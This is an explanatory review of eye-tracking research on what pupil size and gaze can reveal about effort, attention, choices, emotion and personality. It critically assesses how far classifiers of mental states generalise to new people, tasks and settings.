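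The mixed results also make it risky to compare one person's effort with another's. In one study of arithmetic, people who scored higher on an intelligence test had smaller dilations and made fewer mistakes, but in a study of analogies, higher scorers had larger dilations and were faster and more accurate. Dilation can also vary with age. When people searched a list for items they had memorised, young people's pupils widened with the amount to be searched, but older people's did not, although the older people took longer.

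Recent experiments show that researchers cannot always predict which task will widen the pupil more. Grudzien and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, studied why people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them. Participants memorised word pairs, some complete and some with vowels missing from the second word. In the first of four experiments, with 41 people, pupils widened more for the incomplete words, and people later recalled 54 percent of them, compared with 49 percent of the complete ones.

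The second experiment gave one group only complete words and another group only incomplete ones. Pupils again widened more in the group with incomplete words, but both groups recalled 56 percent. If the wider pupils reflected more effort, that effort did not improve recall.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw complete words, words with gaps that were easy to fill, such as "accept" followed by "r_j_ct", and words with gaps that were harder to fill, such as "cabin" followed by "c_v_rn". The easy gaps widened the pupil most, by a small margin, and people remembered those words best. Grudzien and Unsworth had expected the hard gaps to widen it most. They suggest that recognising the right word may itself have widened the pupil, but they cannot separate this from effort in their data, even though they wrote the word lists and knew what each person was seeing.

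A narrow pupil is just as ambiguous. In the digit experiments, people who find the string easy and people who have stopped trying may both have fairly small pupils. Experimenters can tell them apart by checking their answers.

### The controls an experiment needs

The pupil responds much less to effort than to light, so experimenters have to control anything that might change its size by even a tenth of a millimetre between two conditions.

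The most important control is brightness. The conditions should have the same average brightness, but that is not enough, as the pictures of men with dark backgrounds showed. Changes in colour, movement and contrast also affect the pupil. The safest design keeps the display identical and changes only what people do with it, for instance by showing everyone the same pattern and telling them to attend to different parts of it. In studies of emotional pictures, the pictures have to differ, so researchers match them as closely as they can and accept that some differences remain. They also keep the room moderately lit, because in very bright or very dark rooms the pupil is already close to its smallest or largest size and can't respond much.

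Participants should also keep their eyes on the same spot. A sideways glance makes the pupil appear narrower, looking up can take enough effort to widen it, and each eye movement or blink briefly narrows it. If people look around more in one condition than in another, their pupil size may differ even though the mental effort is the same.

Trials need to be slow because the pupil responds later to mental effort than to light, and later still when the trigger is a thought with no clear beginning. Experimenters commonly leave two or three seconds free of other events after the stimulus and at least three seconds between trials. Without these pauses, responses overlap, and experimenters can't tell which event caused each one.

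People should keep still while the tracker records, because even pressing a key widens the pupil. In an experiment where people press a key to say whether a string of letters is a real word, they respond sooner to easy words, so the key press may also widen their pupils sooner. An experimenter who ignored this could conclude that easy words take more effort. Experimenters usually avoid the problem by having people wait about two seconds before they respond.

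Baseline correction adjusts for slow changes in alertness, which make the pupil drift over several seconds or longer. The experimenter subtracts the pupil size just before each stimulus from the sizes that follow, so that every trial starts from zero. If the person blinks during the baseline, the eyelid covers part of the pupil and the software can record a very small size, which makes the normal pupil that follows look like a large dilation. Researchers therefore discard trials with extreme baselines. Even a correctly measured baseline can mislead, because an unusually large pupil is likely to shrink afterwards, and an unusually small one to grow, whatever the person is doing.

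Researchers need to average many trials to reduce the pupil's random variation, and to limit how many comparisons they make. Three seconds of data sampled every 10 milliseconds gives 300 points, and if a researcher tests each one separately, some will probably differ between conditions by chance.

Almost none of these conditions hold for a person walking through a station, and nobody knows which event to use as the start of a trial.

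### Subtracting the light

Some researchers let the light vary and try to remove its effect on pupil size afterwards. Pansara, Navyte and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Emotional Arousal through Pupillary Response*, tested this approach with film clips, whose brightness changes from moment to moment.

Each participant first watched a calibration video that showed plain colours of different brightness for four seconds each. The researchers used this data to fit a curve that predicts the person's pupil size from screen brightness. In early tests with ordinary images, the predictions were poor when someone looked at a bright patch in a dark picture, so the researchers used the brightness of the area around the person's gaze whenever it was higher than the average for the whole image.

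They then treated the measured pupil size as a sum:

measured size = size predicted from light + remainder

The remainder was their estimate of arousal. To test it, they showed 55 people 32 emotional clips, each 10 to 100 seconds long, and asked them to rate their feelings after each one. They excluded eight people, for reasons such as poor calibration or not watching the screen. For the other 47, the average correlation between pupil size and self-reported arousal was 0.26 before the correction and 0.65 after it.

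This is a large improvement, but some of it may come from the method. Pansara and colleagues report fitting part of the light model, including a constant, separately for each clip. If they fitted it to the pupil sizes recorded during the same clip, the remainder would average about zero over the whole clip, however the person felt. They averaged the remainder only over the part of each clip that viewers had marked as emotional, which was the whole clip for some boring videos but only a section of some frightening ones. Part of the higher scores for frightening clips could therefore come from how the scores were calculated.

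A more flexible machine-learning model raised the correlation to 0.77. The researchers tested it each time on a person left out of the training data, but the clips were the same ones used in training. Its inputs included the predicted response to light, which depends on the brightness of the clip, so it may have partly learned to recognise the clips. It also predicted valence with a correlation of 0.60, or 0.57 without the light correction. A model that recognises a clip can also learn how pleasant people usually find it, so this result does not necessarily contradict Bradley's finding that pupils do not reveal valence.

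The light model was off by an average of nearly 8 percent of pupil size in a normally lit laboratory. That error is larger than the effect in the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, where drawings of naked people widened pupils by 5 to 6 percent. Averaging over many seconds of film reduces the error, but a brief view of someone's face provides little data to average.

The effects of light and emotional arousal on the pupil also interact, as those of light and effort do, so they do not simply add up. Other experiments have found that arousal has its strongest effect in dim light. Pansara and colleagues accept simple subtraction as an approximation when brightness varies only a little. They designed their method for laboratories with a screen and ordinary room lighting, not for the large changes in light outdoors.

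The method also requires the person to cooperate by watching the calibration video, which the researchers repeated every 20 minutes in long sessions. The software needs to know what is on the screen and where the person is looking. Someone who films a stranger in the street has no calibration for that person's pupils and usually no record of the light reaching their eyes, so there is no reliable prediction to subtract.

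## Laboratory experiments on gaze and fixations

Gaze can show which object a person is looking at, such as a word, a face or a packet of crisps, while a widening pupil cannot. A researcher who knows what was in view can then ask why the person looked at it. Researchers therefore try to infer more specific things from gaze than from pupil size, such as what someone is trying to find out or which of two snacks they will choose. Many of these inferences are more accurate than guessing, but how much more depends heavily on what the researcher knows besides the position of the eyes.

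### Looking and attending

The psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter built the eye-mind hypothesis into a theory of reading in 1980. The hypothesis implies that the length of a fixation measures how long a word takes to process. This is only roughly true, but researchers can still use fixation lengths to see that rare and unexpected words slow readers down.

In the same year, the psychologist Michael Posner described experiments that separate attention from where the eyes point. A person looks at the centre of a screen, and a cue such as an arrow shows on which side a light will probably appear. People press a key sooner when the light appears on the expected side than on the other, even though their eyes have not moved. Psychologists call this covert attention. McKay, Grainger and colleagues write in *Visual attentional orienting by eye gaze* that visual signals in the surroundings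 can trigger such shifts of attention reflexively. They review one such signal, the direction of another person's eyes. A passenger may therefore notice where a neighbour is looking and attend to that place without looking there.

People can attend to things without looking directly at them, which is called covert attention. This makes it riskier to conclude from someone's gaze that they missed something than that they saw it. A driver whose eyes rest on the car ahead may also be monitoring a cyclist at the kerb. People usually move their eyes to something when they want detail, because only the centre of the retina gives sharp vision. But a reader's mind can wander while their eyes rest on the page, so even a long fixation does not guarantee attention.

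### Inferring a viewer's task

Much of the belief that gaze reveals thought goes back to the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose book appeared in English in 1967. Yarbus recorded one observer looking at a painting by Ilya Repin in which a revolutionary returns from exile to his family. The observer viewed it seven times, for three minutes each, with the head held still and a device attached to the eye, and received different instructions each time. The observer's gaze clustered on the people when the task was to estimate their ages, but spanned almost the whole painting when the task was to remember where everything was.

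Yarbus showed that a viewer's task changes their gaze. In 2012, Michelle Greene and colleagues tested the reverse inference, from gaze to task, by showing people photographs for ten seconds each. Viewers had to memorise the picture, judge its decade, judge how well the people in it knew each other, or judge their wealth. A classifier using summary measures, such as the number and average length of fixations, identified the task 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Human judges who studied the gaze traces also failed to identify it. A classifier could, however, identify the photograph and the viewer from the gaze data better than chance.

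Other researchers then classified the same recordings more accurately. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reached 34.1 percent accuracy with a different type of classifier, and *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* reached 37.9 percent. Greene's failure was therefore partly due to method, but even these classifiers were wrong in most cases. Borji and Itti also ran their own experiment, in which 21 people looked at 15 scenes with Yarbus's seven instructions. Their classifier identified the instruction 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing.

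A much larger replication identified the instructions more accurately. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, recorded 144 people looking at Repin's painting with all seven instructions. They divided the painting into seven regions, such as the returning man, the children and the furniture, and gave a simple classifier the time each person had spent on each region. It identified the instruction in 54.4 percent of cases from these times, and in 51.7 percent from each region's share of the total. Guessing would again be right in 14.3 percent of cases.

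This classifier probably did well because the regions identified what people had looked at. Viewers spent more than half their time looking at the man when asked how long he had been away, and they almost ignored the furniture when judging ages. But everyone received the instructions in the same order, so the classifier may also have detected viewers' growing familiarity with the painting. It was also tested on only one painting.

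Fačevicová and colleagues also show why the length of a look is hard to compare between people. Two observers with the same task divided their attention almost identically, giving the man 46 and 48 percent of their time, but one looked for 18.0 seconds in total and the other for 4.6. Someone comparing only the seconds would conclude that one observer found the man far more interesting.

Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*, trained a neural network on raw eye-movement recordings of students who looked at ordinary photographs while searching the scene for a letter, memorising it or rating how pleasant it was. The network identified the task 52.6 percent of the time in one group of 124 students and 53.7 percent in another of 77, where guessing gives 33 percent. They mixed all the students' trials before splitting them into training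 and test data, so the network had usually seen other trials from the same person and would probably do worse with a stranger.

They also tried a method that had told three tasks apart with 84 percent accuracy in an earlier study, but it did no better than chance on their own recordings. High accuracy on one set of tasks and pictures is therefore poor evidence of accuracy on another.

### Inferring a reader's question

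When people read, researchers can record exactly which text lies under each fixation. Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024), in *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, used eye-movement recordings of 360 people reading newspaper paragraphs. Half saw a question before each paragraph and read to find the answer, while the other half read for general understanding. Software then had to identify which group a person belonged to from their eye movements on a single paragraph.

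Guessing whether someone was reading to find an answer would be right half the time. People read faster when they are looking for an answer, so reading speed alone gave 60.4 percent accuracy on people and paragraphs that were new to the software. The best software that had only the eye movements reached 64.4 percent, a small gain over reading speed alone. Software that also had the text, and so could match each fixation to a word, reached 88.2 percent.

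If the software is equally accurate for both kinds of reader, an accuracy of 64.4 percent gives a Bayes factor of 64.4 / 35.6, or about 1.8, which is weak evidence by the convention Poldrack cites. An accuracy of 88.2 percent gives a factor of about 7.5, which is moderate evidence.

Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, tried to identify which question a reader was trying to answer from their eye movements. Each paragraph had three possible questions, two of which concerned the same part of the text. The best software chose the right question 49.3 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. It identified the part of the paragraph the question concerned 70.9 percent of the time, against 55 percent for guessing (because two questions share a part). Between two questions about the same part, it was right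 57.3 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The readers' gaze therefore revealed more about where they expected the answer to be than about what they wanted to know.

Hadar and colleagues also tried simpler methods, such as comparing how long a person spent on each word with how closely the word's meaning matched each question. These did little or no better than chance, probably because one person's reading times over one paragraph are noisy. The best software did well mainly with people who lingered on the relevant passage and hurried through the rest. It was also given the text and three candidate questions, and the readers had agreed to look for an answer. Someone reading a timetable on a station platform may have a question that isn't among the candidates.

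### Looking, choosing and liking

People tend to choose the option they look at longer. In 2003, Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The viewers' gaze began to shift towards the chosen face about 0.6 seconds before they chose, according to *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*. Shimojo's team called this shift the gaze cascade and explained it as a loop, in which people look more at what they like and come to like it more by looking at it. The team did not find the shift when people had to pick the less attractive or the rounder face.

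The attentional drift diffusion model, which Ian Krajbich and colleagues published in 2010, describes how looking could influence a choice. In their experiment, 39 hungry people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* reports that people more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both equally.

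The model treats a decision as a running score, x, which starts at zero. The person chooses the left item if x reaches +1 and the right item if it reaches −1. At each small step in time, the score changes according to where the person is looking:

looking left: new x = old x + d × (left value − θ × right value) + noise

looking right: new x = old x + d × (θ × left value − right value) + noise

The values are the person's own earlier ratings, and d sets how fast the score moves. The number θ (theta), between 0 and 1, sets how much the item the person is not looking at still counts. If θ is 1, where the person looks makes no difference.

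For example, a woman might rate the crisps on the left 4 and the chocolate on the right 5. With θ = 0.5, d = 0.05, ten steps a second and no noise, x rises by 0.05 × (4 − 0.5 × 5) = 0.075 per step while she looks at the crisps, and falls by 0.05 × (5 − 0.5 × 4) = 0.15 per step while she looks at the chocolate. She looks at the crisps for 0.8 seconds, which takes x to 0.6, and then at the chocolate for 0.4 seconds, which takes it back to 0. If she then returns to the crisps for 1.4 seconds, x passes +1 and she chooses them. If she keeps looking at the chocolate instead, x passes −1 after another 0.7 seconds and she chooses the chocolate.

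An observer who saw her look at the crisps for 2.2 of 2.6 seconds would correctly predict that she was about to choose them, but would be wrong to conclude that she preferred them, because she had rated the chocolate higher.

### Does looking cause the choice?

In the model, looking at an item helps cause a person to choose it. Some experimental evidence supports this, as people choose an option more often when researchers draw their gaze to it or show it for longer. Bhatnagar and Orquin pool such studies in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) and describe the evidence as mixed and contested.

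Choice could also drive gaze. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, a 2026 reanalysis of several snack experiments, tests two predictions of Krajbich's model, one of which is that the last look should matter more when both items are valuable. With θ at 0.5, looking at one of two items rated 2 pushes the score in proportion to 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, while looking at one of two items rated 8 pushes it in proportion to 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4. In the data, the link between the last look and the choice did not strengthen as the items' value rose, and in some cases it weakened.

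The other prediction is that when people choose the snack they had rated lower, their gaze favours the chosen item by more than usual, because it has to make up for the difference in ratings, as it did for the woman with the crisps. The researchers did not find this stronger gaze bias in any of the datasets.

They propose instead that people often decide first, then look at the item they have chosen while preparing to press the key. This explains the gaze cascade and the tendency to look last at the chosen item. It does not fully explain the link between total looking time and choice, so they conclude that gaze probably reflects the decision both while it forms and after it. A camera may therefore record a shopper's gaze after the shopper has already chosen, which is useful for prediction but gives little evidence about whether looking created the preference.

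### Long looks at things people dislike

People do not always look longer at what they like. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked 31 hungry people to choose the snack they wanted to eat in some trials and the snack they wanted to avoid in others. Participants looked longer at the snack they valued more when choosing what to eat, and at the one they valued less when choosing what to avoid.

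This pattern remained when the researchers left out the last two fixations of each trial, so it doesn't arise only because people look at what they have already chosen. They also found it in 32 other people who judged which of two circles had more dots, or fewer. Other studies have found similar biases in decisions unrelated to preference, contrary to Shimojo's original result. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* attributes these biases to people directing attention to the item that best fits their current task.

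How long someone looks at an object is therefore evidence of its relevance to a question they have, and an observer has to know that question to interpret the look. A shopper who studies a jar of peanut butter for ten seconds may want it or may be checking it for an allergen.

People also look longer at things that puzzle them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, had people read news articles with no label, a one-line label saying that AI had helped produce the article, or a detailed explanation of how it had helped. Fixation time and the number of saccades were higher with the one-line label, but not with the detailed one. The researchers suggest that the short label made readers wary without telling them enough to settle their doubts. Pupil size and readers' own ratings of mental load did not differ significantly between conditions.

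The analysis covered only 34 people, so it could easily have missed a small difference in pupil size. The researchers excluded six others, who said in interviews that they had not noticed or read the label in at least one session. The measurements covered the label and article together, so they do not show which sentence puzzled readers. A publisher who treated longer reading times as a sign of interest would have misinterpreted the data.

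### Threat, anxiety and low mood

In research on emotion, an experimenter shows a threatening or sad picture beside a neutral one, lets people look freely, and records which picture they look at first and how long they look at each. These experiments usually compare people with and without an anxiety disorder or depression. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 33 eye-tracking experiments, Thomas Armstrong and Bunmi Olatunji found that anxious people were quicker to look at threats. Depressed people were not, but they looked less at positive pictures and longer at sad ones.

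These are differences between group averages. Suppose anxious people look at threats longer than calm people do, by an average of half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen anxious person would look longer than a randomly chosen calm one only about 64 percent of the time.

A system that flagged everyone above the midpoint between the two averages would flag about 60 percent of the anxious people and 40 percent of the others, a Bayes factor of 1.5. In a crowd where 10 percent of people were anxious, about 14 percent of those it flagged would be anxious.

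The measure must also give similar results when researchers repeat it on the same person. Stephanie Waechter and colleagues examined this in 2014, using pairs of faces with different expressions and participants who were either high or low in social anxiety. Looking time over the full five seconds of each trial was highly reliable, but the direction of the first look and looking time in the first 1.5 seconds were not. So the measure needs several seconds on each of many pairs of pictures, while a camera in a public place may catch only a glance or two. Even a reliable score shows only that a person looks at the pictures consistently, not that the measure can separate anxious people from calm ones.

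Most of this research also concerns lasting conditions, whereas a traveller who keeps glancing at a man shouting on the platform may just be reacting sensibly to him. Gaze can also carry information about the emotional content of a picture, and *Predicting the Valence of a Scene from Observers’ Eye Movements* explores whether software can use it to tell pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones. Such software would classify the scene rather than the viewer's mood, since a cheerful person can look at a sad photograph.

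### Knowing what was on the screen

A classifier can appear to infer a person's mental state when it has only recognised what they were looking at. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, found a clear case in public recordings of programmers who read two short programs and then answered questions about them. Using only the spread and shape of the fixations, a classifier seemed to separate the programmers who answered correctly from those who did not. It scored 0.72 on people whose data it had not trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

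Most of the wrong answers came after one of the two programs, whose code had a different shape on the screen. Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the right and wrong answers among readers of the same program, which removed any link between a reader's gaze and understanding. The software still scored 0.71 on average, because it had been detecting which program was on the screen. When they compared only people who had read the same program, they found no detectable link between the spread of a reader's gaze and whether that reader had understood the program.

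A person-independent test did not catch this error because the new people had read the same two programs. To catch it, a researcher needs to know what each person saw and to have data from people who saw the same thing in different mental states. Greene's photographs pose the same risk, since the classifier could recognise the picture more easily than the task.

When researchers know what was on the screen, gaze can show which part of a text someone needs or which snack they are about to choose, while pupil size cannot identify the object of interest. In the experiments by Cole and colleagues, leaving out horizontal gaze position significantly lowered the network's accuracy, but leaving out pupil size did not. Pupil size is the better guide to mental effort if the light stays constant. Neither is a good guide to whether a feeling is pleasant, because people look longer both at what they want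 and at what they reject, and their pupils widen at both pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

Knowing the scene helps only if the gaze measurement is precise enough to match each fixation to something in it. Mozaffari and Nadi added random errors, about the size of the gap between lines of text, to recordings of native and non-native readers, and one of their measures became worse at telling the two groups apart. Shubi and colleagues note that when calibration is poor, as it commonly is with webcams, researchers often have to analyse eye movements without the text. Their own software was much less accurate without it. A camera that films only a traveller's face also doesn't record any text the traveller is reading, or the posters, screens and people in front of them.

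## Algorithms that classify mental states from eye data

A classifier is a program that learns to sort examples into categories from examples that people have already sorted. It can combine pupil size, blinks and dozens of gaze measures, so it may detect a state that no single measure reveals. Some classifiers of mental states score far above guessing. Whether such a score applies to a stranger depends on what the developers trained the program to predict and whom they tested it on.

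### From recording to prediction

Developers start with the table of gaze positions and pupil sizes that an eye tracker produces. They discard the moments when the tracker lost the eye, cut the rest into windows of one second to a minute or more, and compute summary numbers, called features, for each window. *GazeMind* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta's Reality Labs and two partner organisations, used seven features: the average duration of fixations, the average duration of saccades and the distance they covered, the share of time the eyes spent in each, the number of blinks and the pupil size. *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits* (Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues, 2018) used 207, some of which counted short sequences such as a long upward saccade followed by a short fixation. Many newer neural networks work from the raw signal instead of computed features.

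Each window also needs a label, such as "high load". The developers set aside some labelled windows for testing and train the software on the rest, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Then they run it on the test windows and count how many it labels correctly.

A classifier's accuracy means little without the score that guessing would reach, which is 33 percent for three equally common classes. If one class is more common than the others, always choosing it scores higher than 33 percent. Many studies therefore report the AUC (area under the curve). For a classifier of mental load, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen high-load window of eye data a higher score than a randomly chosen low-load window. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

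### What the labels stand for

Mental load can't be measured directly, so developers use a substitute, often the task that the experimenter assigned. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) say that their software estimates "task load", the demand a task makes, not cognitive load. Even task-load labels can mislead. Their low-load label for driving covered only periods of rest, so a classifier could score well by detecting whether someone was driving. In one of their video games, they labeled the easy level as low load and the medium level as high, but players did not rate the medium level as significantly harder.

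In *Crouching Task, Hidden State*, Touati and Fekete (2026) tested how much the choice of label matters. They trained classifiers on recordings of people taking a stress test with seven stages: rest with eyes closed, rest with eyes open, waiting, practice, and arithmetic at three levels of difficulty. On 147 recordings of people who were not in the training data, a classifier using only eye-tracker data identified the stage 90.3 percent of the time. Adding brain, heart, skin, face and posture sensors raised this to just 90.8 percent. Guessing would be right about one time in seven, so a developer could easily present the eye-tracker classifier as an excellent stress detector.

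Within any one stage, however, the main classifier's output did not vary with how many sums people got right, how many they missed or how fast they answered. The screen content and the task differed between stages, so people's eyes moved differently, and the classifier had learned to recognise the stage. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so signs of fatigue could have revealed the stage. Mozaffari and Nadi found the same flaw in software that seemed to detect programmers' understanding.

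The other common substitute is self-report. Participants in *GazeMind* said aloud every 15 to 30 seconds how much load they felt, and the researchers applied each answer to the seconds before it. Self-report comes closer to the person's state, but people judge themselves imperfectly and use rating scales differently. On trials designed to be hard, participants reported high load only 45 percent of the time. Many may not have found those trials hard, or may have misjudged their effort, and we cannot tell which from the labels.

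Mind wandering is even harder to label because people often don't notice it. Some researchers ask people to report each lapse they notice, which misses the rest. Others interrupt people to ask what they were thinking about, which samples only a few moments.

### Cognitive load

Oppelt and colleagues recorded 83 people taking a memory test, driving in a simulator and playing two video games, and trained neural networks to distinguish low from high task load. They tested every network on people it had not trained on. Eye tracking alone reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for facial movements and 0.62 for body signals such as heartbeat and sweating. Using eye tracking and body signals together, the networks classified about 75 percent of 40-second windows correctly, where guessing would get about 50 percent right.

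The most useful eye measure depended on the task. Pupil size alone scored 0.80 on the memory test and 0.64 in driving, while eye movements alone scored 0.70 and 0.83. Oppelt and colleagues think the eye movements reflected how much drivers had to look around, not mental effort itself.

*GazeMind* uses a large language model to classify cognitive load from gaze data. The researchers recorded 152 people wearing eye-tracking glasses while they solved reading puzzles, played a card game with a partner and did a listening task that tested memory. For each assessment, software gives the language model a text table of features from the last five seconds, showing how far each value lies from the population average. It adds rules for the current task, which a language model wrote beforehand from the training data. One rule, for example, links wider pupils and longer fixations to higher load in reading.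 The software also includes a short profile of the wearer, such as "Low-Reactor" for someone whose pupils change little, and three labelled examples from other people with the same profile doing the same task. The language model then chooses low, moderate or high load and writes a short explanation.

The system drew its rules and examples from 106 people and was right 62.7 percent of the time on the other 46. Seven conventional classifiers reached between 33 and 38 percent, close to guessing. The language model, GPT-4o, reached 39.6 percent when given only the table and definitions of the features. Adding labelled examples helped most, raising accuracy from 49.1 to 62.7 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better with the same inputs.

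The 62.7 percent accuracy with a five-second window is probably somewhat overstated. Accuracy was 51.9 percent with a three-second window and 56.1 percent with a ten-second window. The researchers describe a training group and a test group, but no third group for choosing settings such as window length. If they chose five seconds because it worked best on the test group, they should expect lower accuracy on another 46 people.

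They also argue that the system is near the limit of what is possible, because participants agreed on the label for trials of the same difficulty only about 61 percent of the time. But two people can feel different loads while solving the same puzzle, so the 61 percent reflects real differences between people as well as errors in the labels. It does not limit how well a system could assess one person.

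In *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, Bend, Gödker and colleagues (2026) compared eye measures with drivers' own ratings, without using a classifier. Only 50 of the 105 participants in their simulator study provided usable eye data, largely because an earlier tracker had failed repeatedly. Each person drove simple and complex stretches of road and rated the load of each on a questionnaire designed for driving.

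As expected, on complex roads fixations averaged about 12 milliseconds longer, drivers blinked about 1.5 times a minute less, and the average rating rose by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the drivers whose ratings rose most tended to have fixations that lengthened less (a correlation of −0.29), and changes in pupil size had no significant link with changes in the ratings. A system that inferred higher load from longer fixations would therefore tend to rank these drivers in the wrong order. Bend and colleagues suggest that the ratings mostly reflected how crowded the scene looked, while fixation length reflected thinking. The pupil result is weak evidence either way, because the study had no baseline measurement and brightness may have varied.

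### Mind wandering, emotion and personality

In *Gaze-based detection of mind wandering during audio-guided panorama viewing*, Kwok, Kiefer and colleagues (2024) report one of the better results for mind wandering. They had 27 people look at a city panorama while listening to an audio guide, and their classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.80 from one-second windows. They then tested the method again on data from a second study with 31 people.

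A classifier like this may not work in another setting, because concentration and daydreaming can look alike. *Mind Wandering in a Multimodal Reading Setting* reviews earlier evidence that people make fewer and longer fixations when their attention turns inward. The drivers in the simulator did the same when the road became more complex.

For emotion, *egoEMOTION* (2025) introduced a dataset from glasses that record eye-tracking video, pulse and head movement. Participants did ordinary activities and tasks meant to provoke emotions, and reported how they felt. A simple classifier estimated their feelings better from the glasses' signals than from standard body sensors. This comparison helps in choosing between sensors, but it doesn't show how often the estimates are right, and the advantage may come partly from pulse and movement. Pansara and colleagues' high laboratory score for arousal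 came from a model tested on the same film clips it had trained on.

Hoppe and colleagues tried to infer personality from eye movements. They gave 50 students and staff at an Australian university head-mounted eye trackers and five Australian dollars, and sent them to buy something from a campus shop. The participants then filled in personality questionnaires. After losing or excluding eight recordings, the researchers divided the remaining 42 people into low, medium and high scorers on each trait, and tested classifiers on people whose data had not been used to train them.

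F1 scores combine how often a predicted class is correct with the share of that class the software finds. Guessing gives about 33 percent on this measure. The classifiers scored 48.6 percent for extraversion, 45.9 for agreeableness, 43.1 for conscientiousness, 40.3 for neuroticism and 37.1 for perceptual curiosity (interest in new sights and sounds). They did worse than guessing for openness, at 30.8 percent, and for a second curiosity questionnaire, at 27.2 percent.

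The researchers call the first five results reliable, but the sample is too small to support that. They calculated confidence intervals by retraining the classifier 100 times on the same 42 people, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about who happened to take part. With 42 people, chance alone would typically shift a score near 33 percent by about seven points in either direction. The neuroticism score is about that far above guessing, a gap chance would often produce. The extraversion score is about twice as far above, which is better evidence.

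In a later study of 91 people, *The way we look at an image or a webpage* (Le Bras, Allibe and Doré-Mazars, 2024), extraversion did not correlate with any of the measures of how people look at pictures and web pages. Both results could be correct, because walking to a shop is a different situation, but then the link would hold only in some settings.

### New people, new tasks, new laboratories

The easiest test for a classifier uses the same people it was trained on. If developers cut each person's recording into short windows and divide the windows at random, neighbouring windows from one person end up in both the training and test sets, and the software can score well by recognising the person. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026), which estimated load from brain waves, split its data this way. The researchers acknowledge that the split gives optimistic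 results and expect lower accuracy on new people, which they had not yet measured.

Eye data carry the same risk because eye habits vary from person to person. In the study by Bend and colleagues, differences between people accounted for 87 to 90 percent of the variation in blink rate, fixation length and fixation rate that remained after accounting for the road. By a rough calculation from their figures, people's typical fixation lengths differed by about 50 milliseconds, four times the effect of a complex road. A classifier trained on data from a person can learn what is normal for them, but it lacks that baseline for a stranger.

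A classifier's performance can drop more on a new task than on a new person. Oppelt and colleagues trained networks on each task and tested them on other people doing the same task, then repeated the test with networks trained only on the other tasks. They combined eye tracking with body signals and measured performance by AUC.

| Task in the test | Trained on the same task | Trained only on other tasks |
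|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| *Overcooked! 2* (cooking game) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* (flying game) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Driving simulator | 0.88 | 0.41 |

A score of 0.41 is worse than guessing, so during driving the network more often gave the higher load score to the lower-load window. It was also confident, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 7 to 45 percentage points, so a user could not have recognized the failure from its probabilities.

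The researchers recorded two groups of people at different times, so they could test the network on a new group doing a familiar task. On the same memory test, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for one group and from 0.80 to 0.58 for the other. When both the group and the game were new, the AUC for the two games dropped to 0.52 and 0.58. The losses for the games in the table were therefore small partly because the network had trained on other recordings from the same study.

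*GazeMind* also lost accuracy when the researchers swapped its rules between tasks. On the reading puzzles, it was right 65.0 percent of the time with the proper rules and 53.2 percent with rules from the card game. On the card game, using the rules from the reading puzzles lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points. *GazeMind* still had labelled examples from the correct task, so its accuracy would probably fall further on a completely unfamiliar activity.

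Touati and Fekete applied their main classifier, unchanged, to 177 sessions in which people followed moving discs on a screen. It separated rest from tracking with an AUC of 0.96, but easy from hard tracking with an AUC of only 0.64. When people repeated the same level of difficulty, its output was unrelated to how hard they said each round was.

Part of the trouble may be that people move their eyes differently in different activities. Maquiling and Kasneci (2026), in *The Language of Looking*, trained models to predict the next eye movement from the previous ones, using recordings of everyday activities, natural reading, visual search and sentence reading. Models nearly always predicted a dataset less well when they had been trained on a different one. The same individual movements occurred across datasets, but in different orders.

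### What gaze "may" reveal

In *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?*, Kröger and colleagues (2020) drew on research from many fields to list the personal information that eye-tracking data "may implicitly contain". The list covers a person's identity, age, gender, ethnicity, body weight, personality, skills, interests, fears, sexual preferences, emotional state and drug habits. They add that some eye measures can help diagnose physical and mental illness. The Weizenbaum Institute's web summary of the review, *Eye Tracking*, lists these as categories that "can be inferred". *From Gaze to Data* (2025) gives a similar warning about feeding gaze data to generative AI.

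A company could try to extract anything on this list from eye-tracking data, which is a sensible reason to protect the data. But the entries rest on different kinds of evidence, so the list is a poor guide to what a system can correctly conclude about one person.

Among inferences from eye data, identity has the strongest evidence at the individual level, because identification tests measure whether software can match a recording to one person among many. The stable personal habits that make it hard to judge a stranger's mental load also make identification easier. A system might therefore be better at recognising a bystander it has recorded before than at inferring what that person feels.

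Researchers have also tested whether eye data can predict an individual's personality, emotional state and some skills, but these tests have the weaknesses described above. Inferring a person's interests requires knowing what was in view and why the person looked at it.

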